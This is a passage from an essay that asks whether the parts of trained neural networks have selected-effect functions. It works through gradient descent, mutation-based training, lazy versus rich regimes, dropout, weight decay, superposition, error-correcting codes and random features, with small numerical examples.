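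A single weight is enough to see why this procedure resembles gradient descent. Let $g$ be the slope of the loss at the weight's current value, so that a small mutation $\epsilon$ changes the loss by about $g\epsilon$. Mutations in the two directions are equally likely, so if the procedure kept them all, the average change would be zero. But it rejects a fraction $\beta g\epsilon$ of the mutations that raise the loss. This subtracts $\beta g\epsilon^2$ on average over the harmful half of the mutations. The average of $\epsilon^2$ over all mutations is $\sigma^2$, and the harmful half contributes half of that, so

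$$\text{average change per step} \approx -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,g .$$

This is a step of gradient descent with step size $\beta\sigma^2/2$. In a single run, the weight also jitters a lot. With $g = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it drifts downhill by 0.01 per step on average, while a typical mutation moves it by 0.1. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the jitter grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. If the slope stays the same, the two are equal after 100 steps, and the drift is ten times larger after 10,000 steps.

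Whitelam and colleagues also found that if the procedure never accepts a harmful mutation, the average change still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

The result holds for any network architecture, but it is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations. In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues also observed the correspondence with finite mutations, in both shallow and deep networks. The loss must depend only on the weights and other fixed quantities, but most training computes it on a new random batch of examples at each step, which adds a different kind of noise from that of the mutations. The mutation noise disappears only in an average over many independent runs from the same starting point, and if those runs drift far apart, their average need not follow the path of any single run of gradient descent. More elaborate forms of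 evolution, in which populations of networks exchange information or the connections themselves mutate, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

Training by mutation has the rivals that gradient descent lacks. The current network and its mutated copy both exist, at least long enough for someone to measure their losses, and only one of them survives. On Garson's measure, that is a population of two with complete linkage. Mutation and gradient descent could produce two networks with identical weights. In both, each weight would have its value because neighbouring values gave a higher loss. Yet a strict reading of Garson's definition would allow functions in the network produced by mutation and rule them out in the one produced by gradient descent.

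On the selected-effect theory, a part's function depends on its history, so a perfect duplicate of a heart that came together by chance would have no function. Someone could accept that the parts of a trained network have no functions either. But unlike the duplicate, the network was shaped by feedback at every step of gradient descent.

Garson's argument against requiring copying seems to apply to requiring actual rivals too. A history of gradient descent explains why a weight has its value, separates the effects that changed the loss from those that didn't, and sets a standard that the finished network can later fail to meet. Dropping the requirement doesn't give a function to the man's grip on the electrified pole, because the current would hold his hand there whether or not another grip did better, whereas a gradient step depends on whether a different weight would do better. It is more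 reasonable to accept that possible rivals are enough than to conclude that two networks with the same weights, both shaped by the same loss, differ completely in whether they have functions. Anyone who insists on actual rivals can still use Shea's account, which assigns functions to the whole system.

The correspondence doesn't extend this conclusion to parts, because each mutation changes all the weights at once and the procedure keeps or rejects those changes together. In the small classifier, a helpful change to one weight would come with changes to 197 others, many of them useless or slightly harmful. A single accepted mutation therefore doesn't show whether the change to any particular weight helped, just as a single ball at the bottom of Sober's toy doesn't show whether size or colour got it there.

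### Choosing among random weights

At least one training method makes a network's parts compete without changing them. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every weight a random value and never changed it. They trained only the choice of which connections the network would use.

Their reason for expecting this to work is that a large network contains an enormous number of smaller ones. There are more than $10^{58}$ ways to choose half of the small classifier's 198 numbers, for example. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good at the task, and there are $S$ subnetworks, the probability that none of them is good is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as $S$ grows. (This treats the subnetworks as independent, though in fact they overlap.)

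Ramanujan and colleagues searched for a good subnetwork by giving each connection a score. The network uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, say the top 30%. A connection's score rises if its contribution moves the next neuron's input in the direction that would lower the loss, and falls if it moves the input the other way. Unused connections have their scores updated too, so they can be selected later.

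Suppose more input to a neuron would lower the loss, with a slope of −1. Connection A is unused, has a score of 0.49 and would add 0.3 to the input. Connection B is in use, has a score of 0.51 and subtracts 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, A's score rises to 0.52 and B's falls to 0.49. If there is room for only one of them, A replaces B, the neuron's input rises by 0.5, and the loss falls. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that any such swap between two connections into the same neuron lowers the loss on the current batch of examples, provided the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the subnetwork stays fixed.

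Ramanujan and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. As networks got wider and deeper, their best subnetworks with random weights came to match the accuracy of the full networks with trained weights. An earlier method, which included each connection with a learned probability, had found subnetworks with random weights that classified 65.4% of these pictures correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, a subnetwork of a 50-layer network with random weights matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer classifier, and had fewer weights.

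This is selection in nearly as literal a sense as the competition between synapses. The connections exist before training starts and compete for a limited number of places in each layer, so they meet the requirement for actual rivals. Some of them win because of their effect on the loss. But gradient descent updates the scores, and it selects among the connections by steering those scores. The same training run can therefore count as steering or as selection, depending on whether one follows the scores or the connections.

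The competition is between single connections, so it is less clear how much function it gives to anything larger. A connection wins by moving one neuron's input in a helpful direction. A neuron that responds to horses would be the joint result of many such wins, and it never had to compete with another neuron for its place.

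## Does training act on each part or only on the whole network?

Ordinary training also gives each weight its own feedback, even though the loss measures only the output of the whole network. Gradient descent uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss.

Consider the weight $w_{ji}$ that connects pixel $i$ to neuron $j$ in the small classifier. A small change in this weight alters the neuron's sum in proportion to the pixel's brightness $x_i$. If the neuron is active, its activation changes by the same amount. The activation alters the score in proportion to the readout weight $v_j$, and the score alters the loss at a rate of $p-y$. The chain rule multiplies these rates together:

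$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = (p-y)\; v_j\; x_i \quad \text{if neuron } j \text{ is active, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For the horse picture in the earlier example, $p-y$ was about −0.38. For a pixel with brightness 0.8, the slope is about −0.15 for the first neuron, 0 for the inactive second neuron and +0.15 for the third, whose readout weight is negative. A training step therefore makes the first neuron respond more strongly to this picture and the third less strongly. In deeper networks, the same calculation runs backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Simon, Kunin and colleagues stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. Biologists, by contrast, usually have to infer past selection pressures from what survived.

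The commenter's claim that training puts no pressure on individual parts is therefore false for weights. It is also false for neurons, because the gradients of all the weights into neuron $j$ share the factor $(p-y)v_j$, which measures how a small increase in that neuron's activation affects the loss. Training also acts on directions, although no single weight corresponds to one. These factors are proportional to the three neurons' readout weights, so a step that moves each weight along its own slope also moves the active neurons' activations along the readout direction and strengthens it.

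In a circuit, the slope for an earlier weight contains the later weights as factors. While $v_j$ is zero, the neuron's output has no effect, so training doesn't adjust the weights into it. Similarly, in the signalling systems that Christie and colleagues discussed, sending a signal brings no advantage until a receiver responds. Networks usually avoid this problem because they start with random weights, hardly any of which are exactly zero.

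Natural selection can act on single genes because copies of a gene occur in many bodies, alongside many combinations of other genes. One animal's fate is weak evidence about any of its genes, but a variant tends to spread if its carriers leave more offspring on average, and averaging over carriers separates its effect from the effects of the other genes. Gradient descent instead calculates each weight's effect directly, in a single network. It averages over training examples, but it evaluates each weight only with the other weights at their current values.

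### Two cues and one error

A very small example shows how much the company matters. Suppose a network's output on a picture of a horse is the sum of two contributions, $a$ from a neuron that responds to fur and $b$ from a neuron that responds to hooves. Training can adjust both contributions. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 1-a-b .$$

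How strongly training pushes on one part depends on how much error the other parts leave. If the target output is 1, and the fur neuron contributes 0.6 and the hoof neuron 0.3, the remaining error is 0.1, and gradient descent pushes both contributions up with a strength of 0.1. Without the fur neuron, the push on the hoof neuron would be 0.7, seven times as strong, even though the hoof neuron would respond to exactly the same things.

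As training continues, both contributions grow equally until they reach 0.65 and 0.35. The error is then zero, so training stops changing the neurons. If a perfect horse detector appeared at this point with no influence on the output, training would give it none, because there would be no error left to reduce. So how useful a part is on its own doesn't determine whether training will strengthen it.

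A slope of zero doesn't mean that a part contributes nothing, either. Silencing the fur neuron now would raise the loss from 0 to about 0.21. Ablation can therefore give a different result from the gradient, which measures only the effect of a slight change.

Suppose someone weakens the fur contribution from 0.65 to 0.45 and then resumes training. The error is now 0.2, so training raises both contributions by 0.1, leaving fur at 0.55 and the other at 0.45. This restores the total but not the fur neuron's original share. On Godfrey-Smith's view, which ties function to recent maintenance by selection, this suggests that the sum is a stronger candidate for a function than the individual shares, which depend on where training started.

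Training also strengthens whatever reduces the remaining error, even if it doesn't detect horses. Suppose the training pictures include a cow at night, with both fur and hooves. The output is 1 and should be 0. A third neuron, which responds to darkness and has no influence yet, receives a push of −1. If all the horses in training appear in daylight, the error on the horse and cow pictures disappears when fur and hooves together contribute 1 and darkness contributes −1. The third neuron responds to none of these horses, but training gives it influence because it helps the network recognise horses by correcting a mistake that the other two neurons make. Without those two neurons, it would have no mistake to correct.

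### When training barely changes a neuron

Training can act on a part without changing it much. In a sufficiently wide network, thousands of neurons can each contribute to reducing the error, and how much each one changes depends on how the network scales its output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $m$ hidden neurons, with random initial weights of ordinary size. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum is typically about $\sqrt{m}$ in size. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ therefore gives the untrained network an output of ordinary size. Dividing by $m$ instead makes the initial output almost zero, and each neuron must change much more to produce the same final output.

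For a network with 10,000 hidden neurons whose output has to change by about 1, the approximate sizes are:

| | Output divided by √width | Output divided by width |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one neuron's activation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Resulting change in the output | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Combined effect of all 10,000 neurons | 1 | 1 |

The first column describes the lazy regime. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that with this scaling, each hidden neuron's weights and activations change by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, although the combined effect stays large. In the limit of infinite width, what the network learns depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Its value for two examples is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's effect on the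 output for the first example times its effect on the output for the second. The kernel stays constant during training because no single neuron changes enough to alter it.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced this behaviour to the scale of the output rather than to width alone, and showed that small networks can be lazy too. They trained a network of 20 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one with three. When the starting weights were small, the neurons turned towards the directions of the three target neurons, but when the weights were large, they hardly moved. Both networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly. Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 neurons and produced the same contrast by changing only a multiplier on the output, from 0.1 to 30.

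In a lazy network, every weight receives its own gradient, but this explains almost nothing about what a given neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to fur, it does so because of its random starting weights. It therefore fails one test for a selected-effect function, which requires the part to be there because of its advantage. The readout direction is more likely to pass, since thousands of tiny changes add up along it. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that even lazy networks have features that evolve during training, if those features are suitably defined. Training could then shape something spread across the layer while leaving each neuron nearly unchanged.

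In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, individual neurons change substantially. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared the two regimes on XOR, a task in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds. The rich networks came to ignore irrelevant inputs, whereas the lazy ones projected every input into the hidden layer at random. When the training examples left out one region of the inputs, only the rich networks gave correct answers there. Simon and colleagues report that in larger rich networks, groups of neurons specialise in different features of the data. A neuron that has come to ignore an irrelevant input does so because of the effect on the loss, so it is a much better candidate for a selected-effect function than a neuron in a lazy network.

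### Which regime are working networks in?

Chizat and colleagues tested the lazy regime on two standard image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They widened the networks and trained each one twice, once in the usual way and once with a very large multiplier on the output.

| | Lazy training | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, correct on new pictures | 61.7% | 89.7% |
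| ResNet, correct on new pictures | 56.7% | 91.0% |

In the lazy networks, neurons were active on the same inputs after training as before it. The usual networks did much better, so they evidently worked differently. But shaping individual neurons doesn't account for the whole gap. The lazy networks classified only 61% and 55% of their own training pictures correctly, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a numerical difficulty in training such models. Another method, which used fixed random features, classified 84.2% of new pictures correctly. Much of the performance on this task apparently doesn't require shaping any features, though the best results did.

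More recent work generally places practical networks outside the lazy regime. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that they often operate far from it. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the regimes, where a network's position depends on the overall size of its starting weights and on their relative size across layers. The loss also affects whether very wide networks with the standard scaling learn features. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that with the loss used in the small classifier, $-\ln p$, the step size can shrink with only the square root of the width without making training unstable, and the hidden layers then learn features however wide they are. Earlier theory had predicted that the step size would have to shrink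 in proportion to the width itself.

Layers of one network can also differ in how much training changes them. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, adds the output of each block of neurons to a running total. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each block's output by $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Their theory implies that only $\alpha = 1$ keeps every layer out of the lazy regime as networks grow deeper. At 1.9 billion parameters, transformers with this setting needed 11.8% less computation than those using the earlier standard method when both had their best shape, and 34.4% less when both had 179 layers. These reductions suggest that layers in some trained transformers change less than they usefully could, although part of the benefit comes from the setting making it easier to choose a good step size for deep networks.

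The stage of training also matters. Large language models first learn to predict text and are then fine-tuned, which means trained further for particular tasks or behaviour. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning happens in a nearly lazy regime. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes the same for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that can be checked automatically, but this is still a hypothesis. If these claims are right, fine-tuning mostly puts existing parts to new uses. A neuron shaped by predicting text may then help a model refuse a request, even though it wasn't shaped for that purpose, much as feathers that spread because they kept animals warm later helped them fly. In Gould and Vrba's terms, helping to refuse would be one of the neuron's effects, and its function would still come from the earlier training.

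### Dropout and weight decay

Some training methods put extra pressure on individual parts. One is dropout, which Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in *Dropout* (2014). It silences a random selection of neurons at every training step, often half of those in a layer. After training, the network uses all its neurons, with their outputs scaled down to compensate.

Srivastava and colleagues compared dropout to sexual reproduction. Mixing the genes of two parents breaks up combinations that worked well together, so a gene can't depend on a large set of particular other genes being present. Selection therefore favours genes that are useful alone or with only a few others. Dropout likewise trains each neuron alongside a constantly changing set of other neurons, which brings training closer to the way natural selection averages a gene's effect over many bodies.

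Suppose the fur neuron contributes 0.6 and the hoof neuron 0.3, and dropout silences each neuron half the time. When the hoof neuron is active, the push on it is 0.1 if the fur neuron is also active and 0.7 if it isn't, which averages 0.4. The average push on the fur neuron when it is active is only 0.25. The weaker contribution therefore grows faster, and both settle at about 0.67, whatever their starting values. Without dropout, contributions of 5 and −4 would work as well as 0.65 and 0.35, because both pairs add up to 1, but with dropout the first pair would cause large errors whenever just one of the neurons was silenced.

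The finished network halves both contributions, so its output is 0.67, which falls short of the target. The shortfall shrinks as the number of equivalent cues grows. With 100 cues, the same calculation gives an output of 0.99.

Srivastava and colleagues reported that dropout in every layer reduced a classifier's error on CIFAR-10 from about 15% to 12.6%. They also trained two small networks to reproduce images of handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. Both reproduced new digits about equally well. Individual neurons in the network trained without dropout didn't seem to detect anything meaningful, whereas many in the other network responded to strokes, edges or spots. A network's overall performance therefore doesn't show whether its parts are individually useful, and changing the training method can make them so.

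Weight decay, the common penalty on squared weights, can have nearly the opposite effect. Suppose each neuron multiplies its cue by an incoming weight $u$ and an outgoing weight $v$, and the cue has strength $s$, so that the neuron contributes $s\,u\,v$. Weight decay shrinks both weights at a rate $\lambda$. If the remaining error is $e$ and the two weights are equal, they grow only while

$$e\,s > \lambda .$$

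Suppose fur has a strength of 1, hooves have a strength of 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. At first the error is large and both neurons grow. The fur neuron stops growing when the error falls to 0.1. At that error, the push on the hoof neuron is only 0.08, too weak to offset the decay, so the hoof neuron's weights shrink towards zero. The fur neuron ends up contributing 0.9 and the hoof neuron almost nothing. If someone silences the fur neuron, the error rises to nearly 1 and the hoof neuron grows back, provided its weights haven't reached exactly zero.

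This makes the selected-effect case for the surviving neuron fairly strong. It outlasted its rival because only it reduced the error by more than its weights added to the penalty. The balance between error and weight size depends on the strength of the penalty. Simon and colleagues describe the limiting case of an extremely weak penalty and unlimited training time, in which training first minimises the loss and then shrinks the weights as far as it can without raising the loss again.

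### How features share limited room

A network often has more useful features to represent than it has neurons. It may store the extra features by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several unrelated things. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) asked how much room each feature should get to minimize the network's loss.

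They measured this room as capacity. If the vector $W_i$ contains the weights from feature $i$ to all the neurons, the feature's capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity is 1 when its vector is at right angles to all the others and falls as the vectors overlap. The total capacity of all features can't exceed the number of neurons. At the lowest loss, features that share dimensions must all have the same marginal benefit, meaning the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. If one had a higher marginal benefit, moving capacity to it from another would lower the loss. A feature whose marginal benefit stays above this shared level even at full capacity gets a whole dimension, and one whose marginal benefit never reaches it gets no capacity.

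Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simple model. The target is $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its importance, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features. Suppose there are four features and two neurons. Each feature is absent from eight inputs in nine, and otherwise equals 3 or −3 with equal probability. Their formulas then give:

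| Importance of feature | Capacity at lowest loss | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 |

In the simplest arrangement, one neuron represents the first feature and the other combines the second and third. The shared neuron computes approximately

$$(0.82\,x_2 + 0.58\,x_3)^2 = 0.67\,x_2^2 + 0.33\,x_3^2 + 0.94\,x_2x_3 .$$

The last term is an error, since the target contains no such product, but it appears only when both features are present, which happens in one input out of 81. Sharing neurons is worthwhile because rare features seldom appear together. If the features instead followed a bell curve, sharing would never be optimal under these formulas, and the two neurons would represent the two most important features and ignore the others.

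The neuron's mixed response therefore needn't reflect any relation between the second and third features. It also depends on what else the task requires. If the first feature no longer mattered, the network with the lowest loss would give the second and third a full dimension each. In this model, training pressure on components produces mixed responses, which the LessWrong commenter offered as a reason to doubt that such pressure exists. The shared neuron responds to each of its features because doing so lowers the loss, so it would be more natural to credit it with two functions than with none.

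The analysis finds the best allocation but doesn't model the steps of training. Scherlis and colleagues did train small networks, including some with other activation functions, and found that their formulas predicted the broad pattern of which features got full, partial or no capacity. They set the features' importance by hand and assumed that the features were independent, whereas the features of real pictures are correlated and nobody knows the full list of them.

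The allocation also applies more clearly to directions than to neurons, because the model with squared sums can be rotated as freely as a linear network. A rotation can make both neurons respond to the first three features without changing any feature's capacity.

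## Can a network recognise objects when no part is tuned to any object?

The commenter who brought up tarantula legs said the idea requires enough mixed components, neatly arranged. Three neurons met both conditions in the earlier example, but they only had to tell horses from three other things, and they never made mistakes. A harder case has 1,000 classes and parts that are often wrong. Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels, lets us calculate how many parts are enough.

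### Four hundred unreliable parts

Suppose a network has 400 parts and sorts pictures into about 1,000 classes, and a separate coin toss decides whether each part should respond to each class. Each part should then respond to about 500 classes that have nothing in common. One part might be assigned horses, submarines and tarantulas but not cows or zebras. Suppose also that each part is wrong on 30% of pictures, either responding when it shouldn't or failing to respond when it should, and that the parts make their mistakes independently.

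A single part of this kind carries very little information about horses. If all classes are equally common, a picture has a 0.1% chance of showing a horse. When a part that should respond to horses does respond, the chance rises to 0.14%.

Each class has a codeword, which is the pattern of 400 responses and non-responses it would produce if no part responded incorrectly. The network compares the actual pattern with all 1,000 codewords and chooses the class whose codeword differs from it in the fewest places.

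Suppose the picture shows a horse and the network must choose between horse and zebra. Only the $d$ parts that should respond to one animal and not the other affect the choice, because any other part counts equally for both, whatever it does. Each of these $d$ parts agrees with the horse codeword when it is right and with the zebra codeword when it is wrong. So the network can mistake the horse for a zebra only if at least half of the $d$ parts are wrong.

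On average, 30% of them are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, gives

$$P(\text{at least half are wrong}) \le e^{-2d(0.5-0.3)^2} = e^{-0.08d}.$$

With $d = 144$, about 43 of the parts are wrong on a typical picture, and at least 72 would have to be wrong for the network to mistake one object for another. The probability of that is at most about 1 in 100,000, according to the bound.

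The horse has 999 rivals, and the probability that at least one of them beats it can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. If each rival differs from the horse on at least 144 parts, then

$$P(\text{error}) \le 999\,e^{-0.08\times 144} \approx 0.0099,$$

which is just under 1%.

We still need to check that 400 random parts give every pair of classes at least 144 differences. Two classes differ on 200 parts on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so 144 is more than five standard deviations below the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given pair has fewer than 144 differences is below 1 in 10 million. There are 499,500 pairs, so the probability that at least one falls short is below 5%. Most random assignments therefore work for every class, and if one doesn't, we can toss the coins again.

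If the parts never made mistakes, ten could be enough, because ten parts can produce 1,024 different patterns. The other 390 correct errors. The calculation is conservative because it is based on the closest pair of classes. If the error is instead averaged over all classes and all coin tosses, 294 parts are enough to bring the bound below 1%.

Parts tuned to single objects would do much worse at this level of reliability. If the network had 1,000 detectors, one for each class, and each was wrong on 30% of pictures, a picture of a horse would set off about 300 of the wrong detectors. The comparison is a little unfair, because a horse detector could be right on 99.9% of pictures by never responding. But it does show that the combined accuracy of the 400 parts doesn't come from tuning.

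### Units trained to do arbitrary jobs

Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, built classifiers by giving each class a codeword and training a separate yes-or-no output for each position in it. In their example of a 15-position code for handwritten digits, one output has to respond only to 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9. The codewords for any two digits differ in at least seven positions, so the code can correct up to three errors.

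They tried such codes with neural networks and with decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests. One task was to pronounce English words letter by letter. The table gives the percentage of letters that each system pronounced correctly.

| Outputs | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| One for each class | 68.6% | 72.9% |
| Chosen to be meaningful | 66.7% | 71.5% |
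| Error-correcting code | 74.3% | 74.9% |

Outputs with a recognisable meaning had no advantage here. When Dietterich and Bakiri randomly reassigned the codewords to the classes five times, the decision trees' accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 73.8%, so it hardly mattered which classes an output grouped together. Across all their tasks, neural networks using the codes did significantly better than networks with one output per class in three of five tests. The advantage in recognising printed letters disappeared with the largest training set.

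The code also made each output harder to compute, since 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9 share no simple visual property. The best network for the printed letters had 200 hidden neurons with a code and 120 without one. For a task with spoken letters, the best network had 156 with a code and 78 without. A code can therefore use fewer outputs than there are classes but require more hidden neurons.

These outputs are mixed in the way the commenter described, even though gradient descent trained each one directly to respond to its own set of classes.

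### When parts make the same mistakes

The calculation for the 400 parts depends heavily on their mistakes being independent. Suppose 5% of pictures are so dark that every part responds at random, and each part is wrong on just under 29% of the rest. Each part is still wrong on 30% of pictures overall. But on the dark ones the network can only guess among 1,000 classes, so its error rate can't fall below about 5%, even with 4 million parts. The correlation between any two parts' errors is only 0.01, which a researcher comparing parts in pairs could easily miss.

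Dietterich and Bakiri knew that their method depended on the outputs making fairly independent errors. They designed codes in which no two outputs had identical or exactly opposite targets, since a learning algorithm would tend to make the same mistakes on both. Even so, they had trained all the outputs with the same algorithm on the same examples, and they expected the errors to be highly correlated. The main question they left open was why the errors were independent enough for the codes to work. They suggested that one reason might be that each output learns a different division of the classes, whereas the members of an ordinary committee of classifiers all learn the same one.

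Boosting avoids the problem by deliberately training parts to make different mistakes. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, asked whether a learning method whose rules are only slightly better than guessing can always produce an accurate classifier. Simply running it many times and taking a vote isn't enough, because the rules might all fail on the same examples. Schapire's method trains three rules on different examples:

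- Rule A learns from ordinary examples.
- Rule B learns from a selection of examples on which A is right only half the time, so B would gain nothing by copying A.
- Rule C learns only from examples on which A and B disagree.

Schapire's method then takes a majority vote of the three rules. If each rule is wrong on at most a fraction $a$ of the kind of examples it learned from, the vote is wrong on at most $3a^2 - 2a^3$ of ordinary examples. This bound equals the error rate of a vote among three rules that are each wrong independently with probability $a$, because exactly two would be wrong with probability $3a^2(1-a)$ and all three with probability $a^3$. Schapire's method guarantees the bound without assuming that the rules' errors are independent.

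With $a = 0.3$, the error falls to 0.216. Treating each trio as one rule and repeating the procedure lowers it to about 0.12, then 0.04, and then 0.005, when the classifier contains 81 of the original rules. But for the method to work, the learner must beat guessing on every possible distribution of examples, including one made up almost entirely of hard cases.

Boosting supports the commenter's view that weak parts can add up to accurate recognition, but not the claim that training exerts no pressure on parts. Training shapes rule C only through the examples on which A and B disagree. C's vote has no effect where they agree, so it could respond very strangely to those examples without making the trio less accurate. Someone who examined C alone might see no pattern in its responses, even though it has a clear job in the trio.

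### Parts that training leaves random

Other methods don't train the parts at all. In some of the earliest neural networks, the units in the first layer were randomly connected, and training adjusted only what came after them. Rahimi and Recht revived this approach in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) to save computing time. They passed the input through randomly chosen functions and trained only a weighted sum of the results. On large tasks, this method outperformed the best kernel machines of the time, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples.

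Their follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), compared random parts with chosen ones. Every part was a decision stump, which checks whether one measurement is above or below a threshold. AdaBoost, a later form of boosting, chose its stumps to reduce the remaining error, whereas the random method picked the measurement and the threshold at random. On three tasks, none of which involved images, the random method was almost as accurate and 10 to 1,000 times faster, but it needed more stumps. In one task, about 200 of the 223 measurements were irrelevant, so roughly nine in ten random stumps must have checked an irrelevant one.

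*Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* also proves that, with $K$ random parts and plenty of training examples, the expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Halving this limit takes four times as many parts. The best achievable loss here is the lowest among solutions that don't depend heavily on parts the random draw is unlikely to produce.

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested image classifiers with random features. Image classifiers usually include batch normalisation, which gives each feature's input a standard average and spread, then multiplies the result by one trainable number and adds another. Frankle and colleagues trained only these two numbers for each feature and left every other weight at its random starting value. Training could therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse a random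 feature and shift its threshold.

A 110-layer network trained in this way classified 69.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, although training had changed only 8,300 of its 1.7 million numbers. The same network with all its weights trained reached 93.3%. Accuracy rose with more random features, to 82% in a network with 866 layers. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the best results for different trainable parts were:

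| What training could change | Correct class among the network's top five |
|---|---|
| Output layer only | 2.7% |
| Batch normalisation only | 32% |
| Both | 57% |

Guessing would give 0.5% accuracy. A deep stack of untouched random features therefore gave the output layer very little useful information, and most of the improvement came from adjusting the features before they reached that layer.

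A feature in the fiftieth layer has random weights, but what it responds to still depends on training, because it combines the outputs of earlier layers, and training has strengthened some of these and switched others off. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that tuning only the normalisation layers of a big enough random network can make it reproduce any given network exactly. The random network needs more parameters than the given network, by a factor of roughly the square root of the given network's width. One of the constructions uses two random layers to reproduce each layer of the original, so if the original contained a neuron tuned to horses, the random network would contain its equivalent. The accuracy of the networks that Frankle and colleagues trained therefore doesn't prove that their hidden parts were untuned.

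### How many more parts does it take?

The 400 parts were a cheap solution because each was right on 70% of pictures. If each part is wrong with probability $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$, the same calculation requires every pair of classes to differ on $\ln(99{,}900)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ parts:

| Error rate of each part | Differences needed between two classes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 30% | 144 |
| 40% | 576 |
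| 45% | 2,303 |
| 49% | 57,560 |

Random assignment takes a little more than twice as many parts, since two classes differ on only about half of them. Making the parts' responses more reliable can greatly reduce the number needed. If the error rate is exactly 50%, no number of parts is enough.

Some tasks come close to that limit. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) lists several on which learned features provably have a computational advantage. One is sparse parity, where the answer is yes if an odd number of a few particular inputs are on. When the inputs are random, no single input predicts the answer better than chance. A useful part has to combine several of the right inputs, which random parts seldom do.

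Random parts can be inefficient even for a much simpler target. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) considered approximating a single neuron, of the kind in the small classifier, with a weighted sum of random features. They proved that if the inputs follow a bell curve and the neuron's weights are large enough, either the number of features or the size of their weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Gradient-based training learns such neurons easily. One intuition is that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, so random features are barely sensitive to the direction the neuron responds to.

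*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) shows that random layers can make non-overlapping classes separable by a weighted sum if the layers are wide enough for the geometry of the classes. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, proved that if gradient descent can learn a family of functions whatever the distribution of the inputs, then a weighted sum of random features can approximate most functions in that family. The number of features needed grows only polynomially with the number of training steps and parameters. The proof shows that a single random feature has some chance of doing slightly better than guessing, and then combines many of them by boosting. The result covers only families that gradient descent can learn under every input distribution, so it doesn't show that trained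 features are unnecessary in general.

Karchmer and Malach think their theorem is better understood as a limit on gradient descent. Random features can efficiently express only relatively simple functions, so gradient descent is also limited to such functions if it has to succeed on every possible distribution. In practice, a classifier has to work only on pictures somewhat like those it was trained on. The theorem doesn't settle whether trained features are much more efficient than random ones on such pictures.

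A network can recognise objects when no part is tuned to any object, but this is weak evidence that ordinary networks work that way. Their training can also change the hidden weights, and gradient descent may build a more reliable cue if that would lower the loss.

### The readout is tuned even when the hidden parts are not

Choosing the closest codeword is the same as taking a weighted sum. Write $r_j = 1$ if part $j$ responds and $-1$ if it is silent, and let $c_j$ be the value that the horse codeword has in that position. The horse score is

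$$s_{\text{horse}} = \sum_{j=1}^{400} c_j\, r_j = 400 - 2\times(\text{number of disagreements}),$$

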